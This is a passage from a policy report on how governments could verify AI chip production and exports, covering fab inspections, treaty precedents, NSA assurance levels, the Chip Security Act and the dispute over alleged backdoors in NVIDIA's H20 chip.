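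Combining checks helps less if they can fail for the same reason. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a change, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the host state controls the cameras, the logs and the choice of samples, it can defeat all three checks with one order, and the combination may be little better than a single check. In the cooperative run, the two laboratories are valuable mainly because different governments control them.

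Checking every chip this thoroughly would be too expensive, so Ilhan and colleagues propose tiers of assurance based on how critical a chip is. For example, a chip used to enforce a treaty's rules could go through the full cooperative run. Ordinary AI processors might only need to be counted and randomly sampled, and phone chips might only need a check that they are phone chips. Tiers would give cheaters a reason to pass off critical chips as less critical ones, much as Huawei obtained its dies through a customer that wasn't on the restricted list. Inspectors would therefore have to sample the lower tiers too, at least to confirm that the chips belong there.

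The neutral verifier that Ilhan and colleagues suggest could protect the fab's secrets by using the cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues describe. The fab could give the verifier a hash of each wafer's record without revealing the record. The verifier would then choose some records at random for the fab to reveal. As with chips, if 1% of the records were false, a sample of about 300 would probably include at least one of them. However, the verifier could detect a false record only by comparing it with something the fab didn't control, such as data from an independent sensor or the wafer itself.

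Finding a neutral verifier could be harder than designing the inspection technique. Only a few companies run leading-edge fabs, and most people qualified to inspect them have worked for one of those companies or their suppliers. An authority that saw the secrets of several foundries would also be an attractive target for spies. States might prefer their own inspectors. Aarne and Petrie allow for an international body, separate national inspections or both, while MIRI's draft has the United States and China verify compliance in parallel. Combining an international body with national inspections would be sensible, because neither country would then depend entirely on an organization that the other might have infiltrated.

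Ilhan and colleagues want to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed". The Pentagon's 2023 review had found that nobody could measure assurance as a whole. A treaty makes this harder, because no measurement in a fab gives the probability that the host government has decided to cheat.

In the Oxford Martin report, Ben Harack and colleagues called for a way to verify leading-edge chip production without exposing its secrets. The April 2026 paper, which Harack also co-wrote, sets out what such a system would need. As far as is publicly known, no commercial fab has yet tried a complete version with inspectors from rival states.

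### The missile-factory precedent

Rival states have let each other's inspectors watch their factories before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, as well as the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that had a similar-looking stage. The ban was hard to check by satellite because both missiles could leave the same building in similar containers.

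The two sides agreed to let American inspectors live near the factory and monitor its gates. The inspectors could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and used an X-ray machine to see enough of the contents to tell the missiles apart. They had no access to the production line, so the Soviet Union could keep its manufacturing methods secret. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, under this treaty and a later one.

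This is good evidence that rivals can accept resident inspectors for many years, and that well-chosen equipment can let inspectors check one narrow fact without exposing everything else. Scher and Thiergart cite the later treaty, START, as a precedent for monitoring the gates of data centers. A similar arrangement at a fab could help inspectors count sealed boxes of wafers without entering the clean room.

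Chips are much easier to hide than missiles. An SS-20 missile was more than 16 m long, whereas the 12,400 hidden dies in the earlier yield example would take up less than eight liters and weigh about 18 kg. One person could carry them out in a backpack. Searching everyone who leaves might stop this at a small plant, but a large fab has a constant flow of staff, contractors, equipment and waste, and the host state could help smuggle the dies out.

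The INF inspectors also had a simpler task. The treaty banned the SS-20 completely, so a single new one would have been a violation. A treaty on AI chips would probably allow production to continue, and inspectors would have to distinguish a small excess from an honest counting error. The INF inspections also offer little precedent for checking whether chips have been tampered with. Inspectors at Votkinsk had to identify the missile in a container, but they did not have to check whether its circuits had been secretly changed. An altered chip can have the same size, weight and label as an approved one, so a machine at the gate would not detect the difference.

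Votkinsk was a Soviet state weapons factory, whereas a modern foundry is a company with customers in many countries who have trade secrets to protect. NVIDIA and Apple might object to inspections at TSMC even if Taiwan, the United States and China had all agreed to them.

The treaty's end shows another limit of monitoring declared factories. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The inspectors at Votkinsk had been watching for ballistic missiles, and a different manufacturer made the disputed missile, so even perfect monitoring at Votkinsk would not have settled the matter. A secret fab would be harder to build than a secret missile workshop, but inspectors at TSMC's gates would be no more likely to see it than the Votkinsk inspectors were to see the cruise missile.

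Harack and colleagues note that work on the treaty's inspection technology began years before the governments signed, partly because engineers had to find methods that would not reveal other military secrets. They expect chip verification to need new hardware too, possibly designed and built by both sides together. If governments wait for a crisis to create the political will that Scher and Thiergart assume, inspectors could be allowed into the fabs before there is any equipment that both sides accept.

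## What the limits mean for policy on trusted hardware

Governments can reduce the amount of inspection they need by choosing rules that depend on fewer claims about the hardware. A cap on the number of AI chips a country may buy can work even if nobody knows exactly what is in their circuits. But if a rule relies on each chip to check a license, a fab could defeat it by weakening the checking circuit. Before writing a rule, a government therefore has to work out which claims about the hardware the rule depends on and how much harm would follow if one of them were false.

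### Matching the checks to the harm

The Pentagon already sorts its custom chips into three levels of assurance, defined in the NSA's 2022 report. An office buying a weapon or another system chooses the level based on how much harm the country would suffer if the system failed or an enemy took control of it. The level determines which attacks the office has to guard against.

| Level | If the system fails | Most demanding attacks to guard against |
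|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US government loses some capability, but essential military operations continue | One easy point of access, public technology, up to about six person-years of work |
| 2 | The consequences are grave, but backups can take over | One difficult point of access or several easy ones, up to 50 person-years |
| 3 | The consequences are extremely grave, may spread across many systems and may threaten the government's existence | Several difficult points of access, a national program |

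An office can give a part a lower level than the system it belongs to. In a level 3 aircraft, a part whose failure would only partly degrade the mission needs level 2, and one whose failure would have a negligible effect needs level 1. But the NSA warns that a part can look less important than it is. A chip that distributes power may be simple and hold no secrets, yet sabotaging it could be catastrophic. The importance of a license-checking circuit in an AI processor could be underestimated in a similar way, because the circuit takes up a tiny part of the die but the rule depends on it.

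The NSA rates attacks by five factors. Three determine how hard an attack is to carry out: the access it needs, the technology, and the investment of people, money and time. The other two are the value of the effect and how well the attacker can aim it at a particular system and moment. Level 1 covers attacks that are useful and easy to carry out. A change that made chips fail at unpredictable times would be hard to aim and might expose the attacker, so an office has to consider it only at level 3.

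This method avoids part of the problem that the Pentagon's 2023 review panel found with "quantifiable assurance", because an office can estimate how much work an attack would take without knowing how often anyone tries it. However, the difficulty of an attack depends on who the attacker is. The NSA rates access through a single cleared American as difficult and access through a foreign-owned supplier as easy. A government that controls a fab has all the access it needs, and may need to do little more than give the company an order to carry out an attack that requires several insiders. Treaty negotiators who borrowed the three levels would have to rate every attack again for the host state, and many would move down to level 1.

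The NSA's August 2026 guidance applies this method to custom chips at level 1. As Rambus summarizes it, the guidance covers a chip from its design requirements to its packaging, delivery and user documentation. If a supplier without accreditation does any of the work, the Pentagon office buying the chip should validate that part separately. The office then decides which threats apply to its chip and chooses among several mitigations.

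The choice of mitigations is useful when a commercial foundry refuses one measure, such as sharing its process data, but accepts another. It also means two chips at level 1 may have gone through quite different checks, so an outsider would need to see the list of mitigations as well as the level.

The guidance is a poor fit for AI processors. It mainly covers packages that contain a single die, while an AI processor shares its package with several stacks of memory. It also leaves out firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, although firmware determines much of what an AI processor does. Level 1 is for systems whose loss a country can tolerate, and a country may not be able to tolerate the loss of a chip that enforces a treaty on dangerous AI. Under Ilhan and colleagues' tiers, such a chip would get the strictest checks.

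Field-programmable gate arrays are chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The factory doesn't know what function a particular chip will perform, so a targeted change would be harder to design. The NSA has also published more guidance for these chips than for custom ones. Its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists best practices for them at all three assurance levels, the last dating from June 2023. A government could therefore follow published guidance for the highest level with a configurable chip, but not yet with a custom one. This is one reason to consider moving the most sensitive function out of the AI processor.

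### Inside the AI chip or beside it

A rule on AI could rely on security features inside the processor, such as a circuit that signs reports about the software the processor runs. The inspecting party would have to trust that circuit and anything else on the die that could bypass it. The inspecting party could instead attach a separate device to the processor or its network cable. The device's task would be much simpler than the processor's, so it could use a small chip made with an old process.

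A small chip would take far less effort to check than an AI processor. Suppose the device uses a 10 mm² chip made at 28 nm, and a laboratory compares it with its layout using the method that Puschner and colleagues tested. At the false-alarm rate in that test, the software would flag about 3,600 unaltered cells, which one person could review in about two weeks. An AI processor with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms, which would take the same person more than two and a half years to review. Both sides could also design the small chip from scratch and leave out the cells that look alike under a microscope.

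A simple device on the cable between servers would miss about 95% of the possible traffic. In a typical server, each of eight NVIDIA H100 processors can exchange data with the others at up to 900 gigabytes a second, while its connection to other servers carries about 50. The device would detect almost nothing of a job that ran entirely inside one server. This matters less for limits on large training runs, because eight H100s would need about four years at full speed to reach the 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

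The device also could not record everything that passed it, because a thousand processors sending 50 gigabytes a second each would produce about 4.3 million terabytes a day. The device could instead keep a small random sample. Inspectors would later ask the owner what the processors had been computing, repeat part of the work on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the result with the sample. Keeping only hashes would save space and protect the owner's secrets, but two runs of the same AI calculation can differ slightly in rounding, which is enough to change the hash.

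The main practical advantage of separate devices is that inspectors can fit them to chips already in use. If the estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips sit eight to a server, one device per server would mean about 2.5 million devices. Making that many small chips would be easy compared with replacing the processors. Installing them would be harder, because inspectors would need access to the data centers and would have to seal the servers so that the owner could not bypass the device with another cable.

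The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in Aarne and Petrie's report are a compromise. A security chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI processor, close enough to monitor its work in detail and stop it if it broke a rule. The rules would be "flexible" because the parties could update them after the chips left the factory. This design could monitor more than a device on a network cable could, but server makers would have to build it in. Anyone who could approve an update alone could also switch off the protection, so the parties would need to require several signatures for each update.

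### The case for features inside the chip

Features inside the chip have several advantages over separate devices. They stay with the chip when someone moves it to another country, whereas a smuggler can unplug a separate device and leave it behind. They can read data before the chip encrypts or sends it. They can also stop a forbidden job, while a device that only records would reveal it afterwards.

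They are also cheaper to introduce because leading AI processors already include some of them. Cloud customers pay for confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's owner while a chip processes it. A regulator could use the keys and signed reports that confidential computing relies on without waiting for a new device, and commercial customers would have their own reasons to look for flaws.

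How much the factory matters depends on whom the regulator distrusts. In export control, the US government mostly worries about the buyer, who had no part in making the chip. NVIDIA and TSMC might be careless, but neither has an obvious reason to secretly sabotage a location check. The regulator can therefore accept a fairly complex on-chip feature after ordinary security testing. In a treaty between rivals, the side with the fab may be the one that wants to cheat. A feature that is good enough against smugglers may then be nearly worthless, and the other side would have to check the whole path from design to delivery.

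### Six overlapping layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, argues that states could use both kinds of hardware and add checks that depend on people. It identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One uses the security features built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring devices, one with taps that record network traffic and the other with sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

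As with the layered checks at a fab, the benefit depends on the layers failing independently. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. If the host state controlled a foundry that made all the chips in the three hardware layers, those layers might count as one, and the chance would be 94%. If the state could also frighten everyone who knew about the violation into silence, the human layers would count as one too, and the chance would fall to 75%.

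The layers should have different makers. States could have the monitoring devices made in an older fab in a third country, or each side could supply its own. The human layers are also useful here because an altered chip can't stop an engineer from speaking up.

Baker and colleagues are cautious about how soon this could work. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attacks, and a system that can monitor AI work worldwide would need protection against abuse by whoever runs it. Six weak layers could also give false confidence. But the approach is more realistic than waiting for a perfect method, since none of the chip-checking methods described so far can completely verify an AI processor.

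### How long the bottleneck will last

Adding features to new chips, or counting chips at the fab, is easier while a few companies make nearly all of them. If several more countries had leading-edge fabs, each would have to agree to the same rules.

The concentration will probably last for some years because new fabs are expensive, governments already restrict the tools they need, and few engineers have the skills to run them. The MATCH Act, a measure in the US defense bill of December 2026, would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former White House official as saying that Congress softened the measure but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several important tools.

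Restrictions also give China more reason to build its own industry. In November 2026 about 600,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The report attributes this to China's reluctance to depend more on American technology. Later that month NVIDIA's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Security features in American chips have no effect on computing that runs on Chinese chips.

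Chips already sold become a smaller problem as the world's stock grows. If the stock doubled every year and nobody retired any chips, those made before a new rule would be half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But there would still be 20.2 million of them, enough for many large training runs, so a strict treaty would have to cover them with separate devices or some other method.

The opportunity is therefore probably temporary, but nobody can say with much confidence when it will end. It is also mainly an opportunity to control how many chips are made, because having few fabs makes chips easier to count but not to verify.

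### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism", meaning a way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It is one of three chip measures in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on December 8, 2026. In *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the Business Times expected Congress to pass the measures within days. As of December 9, Congress had not passed them.

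The Act took more than a year and a half to get this far. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. In early December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called his support significant.

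A mechanism under the Act can be something other than a circuit in the chip. The options in the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks over the network. The department could also accept other methods. The March 2026 version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), keeps a similar choice. These options give very different amounts of assurance.

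An audit can show that the chips are present, but only on the day of the visit. Rehman points out that the text describes the audits as "periodic" and does not require surprise visits, so a cheating owner could prepare. For example, if auditors visited two data centers a week apart, the owner could move the same chips between them and have them counted twice. Auditors could prevent this by visiting both on the same day, or by requiring every chip to authenticate with its secret key.

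A certification is only as reliable as the company that makes it. Under the July 2025 draft, only a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that continuously and securely controls the chips could make one. Accepting a certification is reasonable when it comes from a large cloud company running its own data center, because the company has a lot to lose by lying. A certification would be much weaker evidence about chips that a distributor had resold.

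Network checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. In optical fiber a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. A chip secretly moved from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need roughly 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

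The location check is less useful near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, which adds only about 1.5 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can vary by that much. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off or smuggled, so regulators would need to decide how to treat chips that don't answer. If someone copied a chip's key, another device near the server could sign the answer while the real chip ran in another country. The Act therefore depends on how the manufacturer loaded and protected the keys, but it does not require anyone to verify every transistor.

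Companies have disagreed about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. His account is believable because NVIDIA has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from network delays, using security features already in its processors, as The Decoder reported. Neither the association nor Foster has said whether the method would hold up against an owner determined to cheat.

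The committee's text also limits what the department can demand at first. It gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law, and calls for techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Rehman considers a year too long, given how fast AI is advancing. But the limit means the first mechanisms will probably use software, audits or existing chip features, because a new circuit would take longer to design and manufacture.

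Supporters expect the Act to increase legal trade as well as reduce smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports because it would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread diversion. This is plausible for buyers who don't mind the check, but some will see it as a foreign government's tracking device. China's regulator raised that concern before the Act had passed a committee.

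### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip sold in China. Backdoors are hidden ways to access or control a device. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed mature technologies for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely, and it mentioned US lawmakers' calls for location features (TRT World, 2025). NVIDIA also had to submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

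NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). In a later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that chips should not have kill switches at all and objected to controls that can disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA's optional location software is arguably consistent with this position, since customers decide whether to install it.

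The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence for the allegation, and no public evidence had settled the dispute by late 2026. China's refusal to approve large imports of the newer H200 doesn't settle it either, because China may have refused only to reduce its dependence on foreign chips.

It is hard to see what proof NVIDIA could have submitted. It could have handed over the design files, but the regulator would have needed to confirm that the chips matched them. Taking samples apart would have been slow, and no public test has shown that a laboratory can find every change in a chip this advanced. Even a perfect match between the chip and its layout would have provided little evidence about the firmware, which NVIDIA could change later with an update. Ordinary testing would not have helped much either, because a tester would have had almost no chance of guessing a long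 secret code that triggered a shutdown.

The regulator had a much easier task than NVIDIA, because it needed only one working backdoor to prove its case, while NVIDIA had to rule out every possible one. This imbalance makes such allegations convenient in a trade dispute, whether or not the accuser believes them. It also means that an honest supplier and a dishonest one could submit much the same evidence.

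A buyer in this position may do better to focus on the narrower goal of preventing remote shutdown. A remote shutdown requires a message to reach the chip, so the buyer could keep the chips on an isolated network, allow only approved traffic through a simple device it has checked itself, and refuse updates it has not reviewed. It would then rely mainly on that device rather than the whole AI processor. These measures would not stop a fault set to appear on a certain date or a command hidden in approved data. But they would make remote control considerably harder, and the buyer could take them without NVIDIA's cooperation.

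An openly documented location check would be easier to defend than a hidden one, because buyers could examine the messages it sent and decide whether to accept them. But it would not prove that the chip had no undisclosed functions. If the United States requires location features, its chipmakers should expect more demands like China's, and they will not be able to answer them much better than they can now.

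### Which assurance each policy needs

The table matches common policy goals to the claims they depend on. The methods for the first two goals are fairly mature. Those for license checks and treaty monitoring still need development, and no available method fully meets the last goal.

| Policy goal | Assurance needed | Methods that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop smuggling of exported AI chips | Where each chip is, and that nobody has copied its key | Chip registry, signed custody records, network location checks, surprise audits |
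| Stop foundries from supplying restricted companies through front companies | Who will really use the chips, and how powerful they are | Customer checks, and transistor counts by approved packagers under the foundry due-diligence rule |
| Cap chip production | How many chips each fab makes, and that there are no secret fabs | Wafer and die counts, destruction of rejects, memory sales records, intelligence |
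| Make AI chips enforce a license | Integrity of the license circuit and of anything that could bypass it | Design review, mask checks, random samples taken apart, tests with expired licenses |
| Verify limits on AI training between rivals | Integrity of the monitoring devices, and coverage of every large cluster | Simple devices that both sides design and sample, network and power monitoring, whistleblowers |
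| Buy custom chips for a critical weapon | Integrity of nearly every chip, and often secrecy of the design | Accredited suppliers, process data, power screening, samples from the buyer's own deliveries |
| Prove to a foreign buyer that an AI chip has no backdoor | Absence of any hidden function in the circuits or firmware | None fully; network isolation and control of updates reduce the risk |
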